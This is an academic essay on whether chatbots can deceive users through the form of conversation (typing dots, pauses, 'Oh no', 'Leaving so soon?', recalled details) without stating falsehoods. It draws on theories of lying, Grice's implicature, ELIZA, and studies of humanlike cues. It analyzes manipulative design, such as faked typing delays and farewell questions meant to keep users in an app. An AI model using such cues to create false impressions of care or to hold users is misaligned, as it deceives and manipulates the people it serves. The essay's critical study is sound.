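# Whether an AI can deceive through the form of its conversation without stating anything false

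## Deceiving someone without stating anything

A chatbot's replies contain statements, which are true or false, but they also have a form, which includes their tone, how long they take to appear, and whether they open with an exclamation or end with a question. When people talk to each other, form carries information about the speaker, such as whether he is listening and whether he cares. Designers have given chatbots many of the same features, and researchers disagree about whether a chatbot can deceive someone through them without stating anything false.

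Suppose a user tells a chatbot she had a bad day. Three dots pulse on her screen, as they would if a friend were typing. After a pause, the chatbot replies, "Oh no. Do you want to talk about it?" They talk for a while, and when she says goodbye, it writes, "Leaving so soon?"

The chatbot has asserted nothing in this exchange. To assert something is to put it forward as true, so that others can hold the speaker to it. Nobody can answer "That's false" to three dots, "Oh no", or a question. If the chatbot had written "I'm sad you're leaving", she could have answered that way, because the sentence describes the speaker's state, which it can get right or wrong. The two farewells may still leave her with much the same impression.

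A non-assertoric signal is anything in a conversation that conveys something without asserting it. The dots, the pause, the interjection and both questions are examples. They are also relational cues, because between people such signals indicate care, attention, shared history or attachment. Designers can vary them one at a time. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) describes an experiment with a chatbot that had either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or "bot#156", and a human or machine style of communication. The paper treats waiting time, signaled by "thinking dots" on the screen, as a non-verbal part of the style, so a chatbot's pause can be a deliberate design choice.

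*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) draws a distinction similar to the one between the two farewells. It ranks systems by how much humanness they claim, from a robot vacuum cleaner that claims none to a companion that all but claims to be a person. At the level of "implicit" deception, a system may write "I" and hint at purposes of its own, but it claims no emotions, and the user attributes them to it. At the "explicit" level, it claims emotions outright. "Leaving so soon?" fits the implicit level and "I'm sad you're leaving" the explicit one. The boundary between these levels does not exactly match the one between signals and assertions, because one of the paper's examples of the implicit level is an exercise coach that says "I believe in you!", which is grammatically a statement.

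### ELIZA

The worry dates back to ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes it as the first program designed explicitly for interaction with humans. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that the program looked for a keyword in what the user had typed, cut the sentence up around it, and put the pieces back together inside a stock phrase. One rule could turn any sentence of the form "I am ..." into "How long have you been ...". Weizenbaum compared this to a foreigner who wants to seem interested, or even sympathetic. He hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

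Weizenbaum printed a sample conversation in which ELIZA gives fifteen replies to an unhappy user. Eleven are questions, one is an instruction ("Tell me more about your family"), and two repeat the user's own words. Only one attributes a feeling to the program: "I am sorry to hear you are depressed." Someone checking the transcript for false statements would question that line and almost nothing else. But the questions can still give a false impression. Near the end the user types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend "made you come here", which the user had mentioned a dozen lines before. From a person, this question would show that the listener had remembered the remark and seen a connection. ELIZA asked it because it had found no keyword in the user's message and had retrieved a stored sentence instead.

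Weizenbaum made ELIZA talk like a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without looking stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. In a later interview, quoted in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum said that when a psychiatrist asks about the fishing fleet in San Francisco, nobody wonders why such a smart man doesn't know about it. He stressed in 1966 that it is the patient who assumes the psychiatrist has a reason, and this assumption preserves the patient's sense "of being heard and understood" whether or not it is realistic.

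Weizenbaum also expected that a plain explanation of the program would dispel its magic. But some users went on attributing understanding and empathy to ELIZA after learning how rudimentary it was, as Korducki recounts in an article for the History channel. Weizenbaum was reportedly appalled at the emotional intimacy users sought with it.

### What a lie requires

On the usual understanding of lying, ELIZA could not have lied to its users, except perhaps in the one line about being sorry. No definition of lying is universally accepted, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional one with four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it to be true.

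The second condition concerns what the speaker believes, so a true statement can be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner under interrogation says that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false and wants to mislead his guards, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner has lied. A lie also doesn't have to deceive anyone. A child who says she got no homework today, knowing that she did, has lied even if nobody believes her.

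The chatbot's case depends entirely on the first condition, and distinguishing three kinds of sign shows what that condition excludes. A natural sign indicates something through a causal connection. For example, women going in and out of a door are a sign that it leads to the women's restroom. A sign by resemblance looks like what it stands for, as the figure in a triangular dress on the same door does. A conventional sign, such as the word "WOMEN", has its meaning because people have settled on it. Making a statement requires using conventional signs as part of a language to express a proposition.

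A man who wears a wig or fakes a limp does not lie, because he states nothing. The same is true of an unmarried woman who wears a wedding ring, or someone who wears a police uniform without being a police officer. The ring and the uniform are conventional signs, but wearing them is not making a statement. People who curse, exclaim ("Oh no"), give an order, ask a question ("Leaving so soon?") or say "Hello" are using language, but if none of this amounts to stating something, none of it can be a lie.

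A change in convention can change whether a signal counts as a statement. Nodding in answer to a question is a statement because everyone knows what a nod means. Silence can also be a statement. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror sat silent and kept his hand down when the court questioned the panel. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. By the same reasoning, if a customer service company announced that typing dots appear only when a human employee is typing, showing them for an automatic reply would come close to a false statement. Most chatbot services have no such agreement with their users, so showing the dots isn't a statement.

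Some philosophers find the statement condition too strict, and evidence from ordinary usage supports them. In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) discuss a man named Harry who asks, "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?", although he knows that John doesn't. The question presupposes that John owns one, and Harry means his listener to pick that up. The philosopher Andreas Stokke holds that such a question can mislead but cannot be a lie, because Harry presupposes the falsehood without saying it. But participants in three experiments judged questions of this kind to be lies, even when they could choose to call them misleading or deceptive instead. In a fourth experiment, participants took the same view of commands, exclamations and wishes that carry a presupposition the speaker believes false. An experiment with 623 participants in Viebahn and Wiegmann's *An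 empirical perspective on pictorial lies* (2023) indicates that, in ordinary usage, people can also lie with pictures.

These results don't cover the chatbot's questions. Harry's question presupposes a false claim about John, whereas "Leaving so soon?" presupposes only that the user is leaving, which is true. "Do you want to talk about it?" conveys that the asker is interested in the answer. Viebahn and colleagues recognize that a question can be insincere because the asker lacks that interest, as when someone asks whether a person's family is well without wanting to know, but they didn't test such questions in their experiments. It is therefore an open question whether ordinary speakers would call "Do you want to talk about it?" a lie when the asker isn't interested. On the traditional definition, it isn't one.

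### What deception requires

Deception is a wider category than lying. On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The dictionary definition, to cause someone to believe what is false, leaves out the intention and the knowledge. Most philosophers find it too wide, since it would mean that a white wall deceives people when red light falls on it. Unlike lying, deceiving has to succeed, so if the other person does not end up with a false belief, there has been at most an attempt to deceive.

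More importantly here, the definition does not mention statements. Immanuel Kant gave the example of someone who packs as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Packing is a natural sign of travel, because people usually pack when they are about to leave. A thief who sees the owner packing can infer the usual cause and form the false belief that he is going away, even though the owner has said nothing to him. Bacin (2022) explains in *Lying, Deception, and Dishonesty* that, in Kant's lectures from the 1770s, an untruth counted as a lie only if the speaker had expressly declared that he was willing to share his thoughts. The owner has made no such declaration, so he is not lying by that standard.

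Kant later dropped that demand and defined a lie as an intentional untruth in the expression of one's thoughts. Bacin argues that nothing in the later texts restricts this expression to language. On that reading, a person who feigned an "Oh no" might be lying. This is a minority use of the word "lie", but the feigned "Oh no" can deceive whether or not it counts as one.

People can deceive with the other kinds of sign just as they can with luggage. Someone who posts a smiley face about news that upsets her deceives by resemblance if her friends believe the smile. Someone who wears a wedding ring when unmarried, or a police uniform when not an officer, deceives by convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can also deceive with an interjection, with a question, by saying "Hello" or by keeping silent. Any act that the statement condition excludes from lying can still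 be a deception.

The typing dots are a mixed case. They are a conventional symbol, but when friends message each other, the dots appear because the other person is typing. Users therefore learn to read them the way Kant's thief reads the bag, as the trace of something happening out of sight. When a chatbot displays the same dots, the program may well be computing its reply, or the delay may be there only for effect. Whether the dots suggest anything untrue depends partly on which it is.

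A palter is a true statement that someone uses to make another person believe something false. For example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. Bill Clinton's statement "There is no improper relationship" was true in the present tense but invited people to conclude that there had never been one. An academic who books a hotel room as "Dr." in the hope that the staff will take him for a rich physician is paltering with a title he holds. A chatbot might palter by saying "You mentioned your sister last week." The statement is true because the user's remark is in the stored record, but between people it suggests that the speaker has been thinking about the sister.

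Philosophers disagree about whether paltering, or misleading someone with a true statement, is less wrong than lying. In a standard case, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, in good health, but knows that he has since died in an accident. "Your son is fine" would be a lie, while "I saw your son yesterday and he was fine" would be true but misleading. Many theorists think the misleading answer is less wrong, but others, including Jennifer Saul and Bernard Williams, reject this moral distinction. Neither side denies that both answers would leave the woman with the same false belief.

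A speaker can use a statement that is true, and that implies nothing false, to deceive someone about something else. A man who fakes an accent may tell his listeners only true things about the weather and still mislead them about where he comes from. This is perhaps the closest human parallel to a chatbot's tone, since a chatbot can give an accurate answer about train times in a warm voice.

### Which version of the definition

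The philosopher Thomas Carson set out two variants of the traditional definition of deception. Under one of them, you can deceive someone who already holds a false belief by intentionally causing her to keep it. A user who already thinks of a chatbot as a friend may form no new belief when the typing dots appear. But if the dots sustain the old belief, and someone intends them to, this variant counts that as deception.

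Carson's other variant requires only that the deceiver not think the belief true; he need not think it false. For example, Michael has no opinion about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when in fact it is dangerous. He has deceived her under this variant but not under the traditional definition. Many people who build chatbots may be in Michael's position. A designer who has never formed a view on whether the program cares about anyone, but wants users to feel that it does, would not meet the traditional definition but would meet Carson's if the belief is false.

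James Mahon adds the requirement that the false belief rest on evidence the deceiver produced in order to cause it. Without this requirement, drugging a man until he believes in vampires would count as deceiving him about vampires. Babel and colleagues describe attributing human traits to objects as an automatic process. If a warm tone triggers that process without the user inferring anything, one could argue that her false belief rests on no evidence, and so nobody has deceived her in Mahon's sense. That argument is harder to make for the dots and the questions, because she can treat them as evidence, just as the thief treats the bag.

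Some philosophers also count omissions as deception, such as leaving a child's belief in Santa Claus uncorrected. Babel and colleagues describe a problem they call "Santa Claus AI". They imagine an educational program that tells a child "I learn so much when you read to me!", and they ask when and how anyone should tell the child that the program is not a person. A drawback of the broader definition is that it counts anyone who intentionally lets a mistake stand as a deceiver. Critics reply that leaving a person in ignorance differs from giving her a false belief.

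### From people to chatbots

Form alone can deceive, in principle. The traditional definition and both of Carson's variants allow it, and people deceive each other this way with luggage and jewelry. Whether the chatbot in the example deceives its user depends on what the dots, the "Oh no" and the "Leaving so soon?" convey when they come from a machine, whether she believes it, and whether it is false. It also depends on whether there can be deception if nobody intended her to believe it. The definitions cannot settle these questions.

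Intention matters more for a chatbot than for the man with the suitcase. Once a definition of deception no longer requires a statement or an untruth, intention is mainly what separates a deceiver from a white wall under a red lamp. The man's intention is easy to identify, as is that of Weizenbaum's foreigner, who asks his question to seem sympathetic. ELIZA produced the same question from a rule, and any intention belonged to the person who wrote the rule. Babel and colleagues, who warn about such designs, are inconsistent about whether deception requires intention. They define it as a deliberate act, but a page earlier they apply the word to humanlike design "intentional or unintentional".

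Ethicists who write about chatbots also disagree about this. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) cites Bakir and colleagues, who ask whether some humanlike signals are inherently deceptive and, if not, when deceiving people with them might be acceptable. It contrasts them with Marchegiani, who doubts that humanlike chatbots always deceive in the strict sense, because there may be no intention to mislead. Marchegiani locates the harm in the false beliefs themselves and their effect on a person's autonomy. If Marchegiani is right, "Leaving so soon?" could be morally objectionable even when it isn't strictly deceptive, but critics would still have to show that the user believes something false.

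## What the form of a conversation conveys

"Leaving so soon?" can give a user a false belief only if it conveys something beyond its literal content. The standard account of how people do this comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagined someone asking how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and being told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker suggests, without stating it, that the friend might be tempted to steal. Grice called such a suggestion an implicature, which the hearer works out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating.

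### Grice's maxims

Conversations aren't strings of unconnected remarks. The people in them recognize a common purpose, or at least a direction, which may be as definite as a question to settle or as loose as a casual chat. Under Grice's cooperative principle, each of them should contribute whatever that purpose requires at that point. He sorted the more specific rules, which he called maxims, into four categories:

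- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true, which means avoiding what you believe false and what you have no good evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly.

People expect much the same of each other when they aren't talking. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects his helper to pass him four, and someone baking a cake who needs a spoon doesn't expect a trick one made of rubber. Grice uses the spoon as a parallel for Quality, which suggests how that category could extend to a chatbot's messages. A question or an "Oh no" can be genuine or spurious, even though it can't be true or false.

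Manner is the category closest to form, because it concerns how someone says something. A reviewer could write that a singer sang "Home Sweet Home". If he writes instead that she "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score", he describes the same event, but readers will conclude from his wording alone that the singing was dreadful.

Grice's best-known example is about petrol. A driver standing beside her stranded car tells a passerby that she has run out, and he answers that there is a garage round the corner. Following the general pattern that Grice laid down, she can reason like this:

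1. He has said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. I have no reason to think he isn't cooperating.
3. His answer would be irrelevant to my problem unless he thought that the garage was open and had petrol to sell, or at least that it might be.
4. He knows that I can see this, and he has done nothing to stop me from thinking it.
5. So he intends me to think that the garage may be open, or is at least willing to let me think so.

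His statement would still be true if the garage had closed an hour earlier. If he knew that it had and wanted her to walk there for nothing, he would be paltering. The fifth step requires only that he is willing to let her draw the inference, even if he didn't plan it.

### What a question conveys about the asker

The same reasoning applies, up to a point, to "Do you want to talk about it?" when a user has just typed that she had a bad day. The question is relevant, but asking it would be pointless unless the asker were ready to listen if she said yes. The asker can expect her to work this out and has done nothing to stop her. The question therefore conveys an offer to listen, much as "Could you close the door?", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, conveys a request.

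*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) gives an example that shows how firmly people hold an asker to such an offer. A man at a train station asks a stranger who looks lost whether she needs help finding something. When she says yes and starts to explain, he interrupts to say he was just curious and wishes her luck. The man is rude, but Almotahari thinks he is also incompetent as a communicator, because he doesn't grasp what his own question committed him to.

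For the question to make sense, then, the user must assume that the asker wants an answer and will do something suitable with it. She doesn't have to assume that the asker cares about her, since a hotel receptionist might ask a tearful guest the same question out of duty. The idea of care comes from what she knows about people, especially friends, who mostly ask such things because they are concerned. Grice held that when several explanations would each make sense of a remark, it conveys only that one or another of them is true, and that the list of explanations may be open-ended. The remark about prison, for example, could mean that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are treacherous.

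What a user assumes about a chatbot when she treats it as cooperative depends on the kind of conversation. Grice said that two neighbors chatting over a wall share an aim even though they aren't trying to get anything done, which is that each should, for the time being, identify with the other's passing conversational interests. So a user who treats a chatbot as cooperative while chatting about her day is already supposing that it takes an interest in her, which she wouldn't need to suppose if she were asking about train times.

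Grice also noted that people tacitly understand that a conversation continues until both sides are content to end it; they don't "just shove off". Almotahari cites the sociologist Erving Goffman, who observed that the small talk at the end of a conversation lets people agree to part without offense. This understanding explains much of the effect of "Leaving so soon?". Right after the user's goodbye, the question conveys that the other party hasn't agreed to stop. If the other party were a person, the user would now owe them a reason, or at least a second goodbye.

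### Canceling the message

Grice concluded that implicatures can be canceled because a speaker can always opt out of cooperating. The speaker can cancel one explicitly, by adding a clause, or the context can make it clear that he is opting out. The passerby could say, "There's a garage round the corner, but it may be shut," without contradicting himself. He would contradict himself if he said that there was a garage round the corner and then that there wasn't one. Cancellation can therefore be used to distinguish what someone has implicated from what he has stated.

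Suppose the chatbot adds "I am software and nothing here cares about you" to the end of each message. After "I'm sad you're leaving", the added sentence conflicts with what the chatbot just said, and the user has to decide which to believe. It doesn't contradict any of the following messages, but it changes what they convey.

| Message | What the added sentence removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
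| "Oh no." | The suggestion that her news upset someone | The treatment of her news as bad news |
| "Do you want to talk about it?" | The suggestion that someone is concerned about her | The offer: if she types more, she will get a reply to it |
| "Leaving so soon?" | The suggestion that someone would miss her | The suggestion that she is leaving early, and the pressure to answer |
| "You mentioned your sister last week." | The suggestion that someone has been thinking about her sister | The information that the system stored her remark |

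Only the suggestions about care and attachment disappear. Most of the others are about what the program does, which the user can check. The exception is the pressure to answer, which comes from the user's habits in ending conversations. She can feel it without believing that anyone would miss her.

Rewording the chatbot's messages is another way to separate its offer to hear more from the concern it suggests. Grice held that a paraphrase preserves an implicature that depends on what someone says, but may not preserve one that depends on how they say it. If the chatbot asked, "Enter further details of the bad day?", the offer would remain but most of the suggested concern would be gone. A designer could therefore remove much of that concern by changing the wording, without adding a disclaimer.

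Where the disclaimer appears also matters. According to Grice, a hearer works out an implicature partly from the context, her background knowledge, and the fact or supposed fact that both parties have all of this available and know that they do. A sentence in terms of service that the user has never opened isn't part of that shared knowledge, so it doesn't cancel the implicature for her, and she would be reasoning correctly if she drew the usual inference.

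Even a disclaimer that she reads may not undo the effect, because cancelling an implication withdraws the speaker's commitment to it but doesn't necessarily change what the hearer believes. *Is this a bullshit question?* (Robinson, Alfano and Astola, 2025) discusses people who insinuate something with a question and then claim they were "just asking". This looks like a cancellation, but the hearer has little reason to think it sincere, and the question has already changed what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. A user has better reason to believe a chatbot that calls itself software, but she may still hear concern in a concerned-sounding question out of habit.

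### Evidence and speech

The typing dots don't fit this analysis, because a user doesn't ordinarily reason about what a friend meant by them. They have what *Meaning* (Grice 1957) calls natural meaning. Spots that mean measles are an example, since they indicate measles whether or not anyone wants them to. Someone who says "Those spots mean measles" can't go on to say that the patient hasn't got measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus have non-natural meaning, which depends on what someone means by them. Someone who says that the rings mean the bus is full can add that it isn't full and that the conductor has made a mistake.

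Grice concluded that to mean something non-naturally is, roughly, to intend to produce a belief by getting the audience to recognize that very intention. Intending to produce a belief isn't enough. A man might leave someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective suspects its owner, but he doesn't mean anything non-naturally by the handkerchief. It also isn't enough for the audience to recognize the intention. If someone shows Mr. X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs. X, Mr. X may realize why he is being shown it, but the photograph would have made him suspicious even if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene gives him grounds for suspicion only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him, and not as a doodle.

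Between friends, typing dots work like the photograph, because they appear whether or not the person typing wants anyone to know. If a chatbot's dots track real computation, they are a natural sign of it, though a user may take them for a sign of something more. A designer who adds them only in the hope that users will take them for signs of thought is like the man with the handkerchief, because the trick works best if nobody recognizes the intention behind it.

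The dots implicate nothing, so nobody can cancel them in the way that the passerby can cancel his suggestion about the garage. A notice next to them reading "Nobody is typing" would be contrary evidence, which the user would have to weigh against what she sees. Natural meaning can't be false either, so a misleading signal of this kind is always an imitation of a real one. Red marks painted on a child's face, for example, look like measles spots but don't mean measles.

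Grice's remarks on frowning help with "Oh no", which falls between the dots and the questions. An onlooker can treat a spontaneous frown as a natural sign of displeasure, and will normally reach the same conclusion if the person frowns deliberately to convey displeasure. Grice saw that the intention therefore seems to add nothing, but he replied that a deliberate frown has this effect only if the onlooker takes it as intended to convey displeasure. Someone who knows that an actor is practicing frowns in front of a mirror doesn't conclude that the actor is displeased.

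When a friend on the telephone says "Oh no" involuntarily, the words are a symptom of his dismay, like the spontaneous frown. When he types them, he chooses to, and the reader believes he is dismayed because she thinks he means to convey it. If no dismay produced a chatbot's "Oh no", the words aren't a symptom of dismay. If nobody meant to convey dismay by them either, the user has no such intention to recognize. On Grice's account, a user who kept both points in mind would have no more reason to infer dismay than the person watching the actor.

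### Insincere questions, greetings and apologies

Philosophers usually call it insincerity when something other than a statement misrepresents the speaker. The philosopher J. L. Austin treated an insincere promise as an abuse of the conventions of promising. John Searle later argued, in an account that Robinson and colleagues use, that an assertion expresses a belief, a request a desire, and a promise an intention, whether or not the speaker has that state of mind. Robinson and colleagues add that a question expresses a desire to know, even when it is insincere. By the same reasoning, an apology expresses regret, and a warm greeting expresses pleasure at meeting someone. The legal scholar Stuart Green, whom Viebahn and colleagues quote, says that questions, greetings and apologies can mislead but cannot be lies.

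Andreas Stokke denies that questions can be lies, but he explains how they can be insincere. *Non-Declaratives, Indirect Speech Acts, and Insincerity* (Stokke 2017), the abstract of a talk, treats an utterance that isn't a statement as a way of making it common ground that the speaker has a certain attitude. The utterance is insincere if the speaker lacks that attitude. Stokke adds that exclamations and interjections can be sincere or insincere only if they are communicative acts. An involuntary cry of pain isn't a communicative act in the ordinary sense, so it would be neither.

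Under the test in Stokke's later book chapter *Communicating Attitudes*, a question is insincere if the speaker asks it without consciously intending to avoid giving a wrong impression of his conscious attitudes. If a chatbot has no conscious intentions, every question it asks would count as insincere, including "Which station are you leaving from?" The way to avoid this result is to deny that its questions are communicative acts, but then none of them is insincere. Either way, the test doesn't distinguish a warm question from a neutral one, because it was designed for speakers who have conscious attitudes and sometimes misrepresent them.

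Ordinary speakers distinguish lying from other ways of misleading. In their second experiment, Viebahn and colleagues gave 214 people short stories about someone who deceives another person. Half of the participants could say separately whether the character had lied, misled or deceived. Among them, 91 percent called the question about John's nonexistent Mercedes a lie. Only 40 percent said the same of a therapist who gives a true but misleading answer about a patient's dead son, 30 percent of a man who packs his bags and leaves in a taxi to get rid of an annoying neighbor, and 28 percent of a fake accent. Yet the participants clearly judged all these kinds of behavior to be deceptive and misleading, even those that involved no false statement. Every character in the stories, however, intended to deceive.

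Some insincere questions are harmless. A person passing a coworker in a corridor may ask "How are you?" without waiting for an answer. Robinson and colleagues say this may be a mild case of what they call a bullshit question, but they point out that it often conveys that the speaker cares about the other person and merely lacks the time to listen. The speaker only seems to want an answer, but the goodwill is real. A chatbot that asks "How did your day go?" may be the reverse case, because it will process whatever the user types, at any length, but it is doubtful that it has any goodwill toward the user.

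Their full definition of a bullshit question fits "Leaving so soon?" better. The speaker asks something without caring whether the answer is true, uses the question to do something other than ask, and tries to hide what that is. One of their examples is "What's your star sign?" used as a way of flirting. If the other person objects, the speaker can claim a real interest in astrology. Similarly, a company that wanted to delay users' departures could have its chatbot ask a question, then say the chatbot was only asking. But the definition requires someone to intend the hidden purpose, so it applies only if the company or the program itself had that intention.

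### Standing norms and ulterior ends

The robot ethicists Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell (2017) also make a hidden purpose central to their account of deception, which is designed for machines. The philosopher of technology Danaher describes it in *Robot Betrayal*. On this account, every conversation has standing norms, or shared expectations about its purpose and the rules participants will follow. These are usually Grice's maxims, but when people talk to be polite or build rapport, the rules about truth loosen somewhat. An utterance deceives if it violates the standing norms and serves an ulterior end.

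Isaac and Bridewell illustrate this with a friend who asks what you thought of his poem. You reply, "You must have put a lot of work into it." This evades the question by giving less information than he asked for, which breaks Grice's maxims if they are applied strictly. But it stays within what people expect when a friend shows them a poem, and it preserves the friendship, so on their account it isn't deceptive. The same words could be deceptive if they came from a publisher who wanted the poet to pay for printing.

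On this account, whether a chatbot's message is deceptive depends more on its purpose than on its literal content. Answering bad news with "Oh no" seems similar to the reply about the poem, since politeness calls for it and it may have no other purpose. "Leaving so soon?" would be deceptive if its purpose were to keep the user in the app and if users were entitled to expect that a goodbye would end the conversation. The second condition is hard to assess because people have been talking to chatbots for only a short time and use the same program as a search engine, a colleague and a confidant, whereas friends know roughly what they may expect of each other. Until the norms for chatbots settle, it will often be unclear whether a message violates them.

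Danaher calls the account useful but incomplete, because it covers overt speech acts, such as statements and directives, and so overlooks the humanlike appearance and behavior that worry many critics of social robots. One of his examples, borrowed from other writers, is a robot that turns its eyes away from a person while a hidden camera keeps recording. The robot has told the person nothing, but anyone who sees its eyes turn away will assume it has stopped watching. Danaher grants that Isaac and Bridewell could stretch the idea of a speech act to cover such behavior, but he prefers to include it explicitly, as his own definition of robotic deception does. The same objection applies to typing dots and pauses. Faking a natural sign can violate an expectation, even though the sign itself breaks no rule of conversation.

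Danaher also asks whose ulterior end it is. A very sophisticated machine might acquire deceptive goals of its own, but he thinks that in other cases the end will quite likely trace back to the machine's designers or manufacturers.

### Whether a chatbot can implicate anything

Grice's definition of conversational implicature has three conditions. The hearer is entitled to presume that the speaker is cooperating; to keep that presumption, the hearer must suppose that the speaker believes something beyond what he said; and the speaker thinks the hearer can work this out. A chatbot's messages can satisfy the first two conditions, but the third depends on what the speaker thinks. If a chatbot has no thoughts about what its users can work out, then strictly speaking it implicates nothing, even when they draw conclusions from its messages.

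Philosophers have argued more about whether chatbots can assert. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A language model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. Developers often train models further so that their answers are correct or keep to a given source, and such models may meet it. According to Butlin and Viebahn, these models still fail the second requirement, which follows from assertion being a social practice with rules. A person who makes false statements risks losing other people's trust, but a program has nothing comparable to lose. They add that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy, and that a human is then answerable for the statement.

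Almotahari uses Grice to reach the same conclusion. A cooperative speaker takes proper account of the other person's conversational goal and acts accordingly, which Almotahari calls having "discursive respect". In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives this respect owes it in return. You owe a friend an apology if you walk away while he is in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still answering. Almotahari infers that the chatbot never had discursive respect for you, so it isn't a cooperative speaker. He thinks assertion transmits knowledge in a way that requires the ability to speak cooperatively, so he concludes that a chatbot can't make assertions.

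One objection is that some people feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to video game players who feel uncomfortable about hurting a virtual dog, although they know it isn't a dog. Another objection is that people plainly learn things from machines. He cites two philosophers who ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn the same thing from both. He answers that a language model may transmit knowledge as a reliable clock does. People can learn the time from a clock, but the clock doesn't give them its word. On this view, users treat everything a chatbot writes as evidence, as they do the typing dots.

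The argument is weakest where it moves from what people owe a chatbot to how the chatbot is disposed to behave. Almotahari suggests that people owe discursive respect only to beings that can be harmed by a slight. A critic could accept this and reply that a program might still be reliably disposed to serve the user's conversational goal, which is most of what cooperation involves in practice. Almotahari also relies on the claim that language models are trained to produce plausible text without regard to truth. That describes the initial training better than the later training for correctness, which Butlin and Viebahn treat as a separate case.

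A middle position holds that chatbots make "proto-assertions". Its defenders think that the objections to chatbot assertion are weighty but that the case in favor is too strong to dismiss. They deny both that chatbots speak only as proxies and that users are engaging in a fiction when they treat chatbots as speakers. Drawing on how the ability to assert develops, they argue for a category that falls short of full assertion. If they are right, implicature may need a similar category. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, sees less room for compromise. Speech acts such as assertions and promises create commitments, and he thinks that neither the chatbot's makers nor its users can take these over as its proxies. In his view, either chatbots don't speak at all or people will have to broaden their idea of responsibility.

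None of these positions implies that a user will stop drawing inferences. She reasons from the words, the context, her background knowledge and the presumption that the speaker is cooperating, without being able to inspect the speaker's mind. Grice thought that people learn to rely on cooperation in childhood and would find it an effort to stop. Chatbots' replies are usually relevant and about as informative as the user needs, so people have little reason to try. The habit is also useful, since a stranded driver who is told by a chatbot that there is a garage round the corner would be sensible to conclude that it may be open. The same habit leads a user to hear concern in the question "Do you want to talk about it?"

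An inference of this kind can be reasonable even though nobody meant anything. Suppose a man knocks on a door and a parrot inside calls, "Who's there?" He concludes that somebody is at home and wants to know who he is. The parrot has implicated nothing, and the man's only error was to presume that the words came from a cooperative speaker. He has made an honest mistake if the parrot picked up the phrase by chance, but if its owner taught it the phrase to keep burglars away, the owner intended people at the door to be mistaken, just as Kant's householder intended the thief to be. A chatbot's user usually knows that there is no person on the other side, and only experiments can show how far that knowledge changes what she believes.

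## How human-like cues change what users believe and do

Deception requires a false belief, so the most useful experiments would measure what users believe after a chatbot has paused, sympathized or asked them to stay. Few experiments do this. Researchers more often measure whether people like a chatbot, trust it, confide in it or keep talking to it, all of which can change while their beliefs about the chatbot stay the same.

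### Seven kinds of cue

Most of the cues that researchers discuss belong to one of seven kinds.

| Cue | What it indicates between people | What produces it in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reference ("I think") | A speaker with a lasting point of view | Training on text that people wrote, plus any name and character the company has added |
| Timing (typing dots, a pause, text that appears gradually) | Someone is typing or thinking | Computing time, a programmed delay or animation, or both |
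| Speech fillers ("um", "hmm") | Uncertainty, or attention to the other speaker | A design choice meant to make the conversation sound natural |
| Expressed emotion ("Oh no") | A feeling about the news | Patterns in human writing, strengthened by training on replies that raters preferred |
| Questions about the user ("How was your weekend?") | Interest in the answer | The same training, or an instruction to draw the user out |
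| Memory ("You mentioned your sister") | The speaker has kept the other person in mind | Retrieval of stored text |
| Reluctance at goodbye ("Leaving so soon?") | Enjoyment of the other person's company | Training, or the character a company has written for a companion app |

Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, looked for such cues in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Pi, Character.AI and Replika. In early 2025, one of the two researchers held ten conversations with each, using the same prompts every time, from a question about the weather to "I'm feeling lonely". Most of the chatbots displayed their replies phrase by phrase, as if typing. Claude answered the lonely user with "I'm here for you", and ChatGPT referred to things the user had said before. Sixty sessions with a single observer are enough to show that well-known products use these cues, but not how the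 cues affect users, and Bhat and Long don't claim otherwise.

They oversimplify typing, though, by calling the gradual display technically unnecessary on the grounds that the full reply is typically ready almost at once. A language model generates text one piece at a time, so a program can show the pieces as they arrive, and some models are slow. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tried GPT-5 for an experiment but chose an older model because GPT-5's delays were too long for a flowing conversation. The user can't tell from the screen whether a given pause is real or added.

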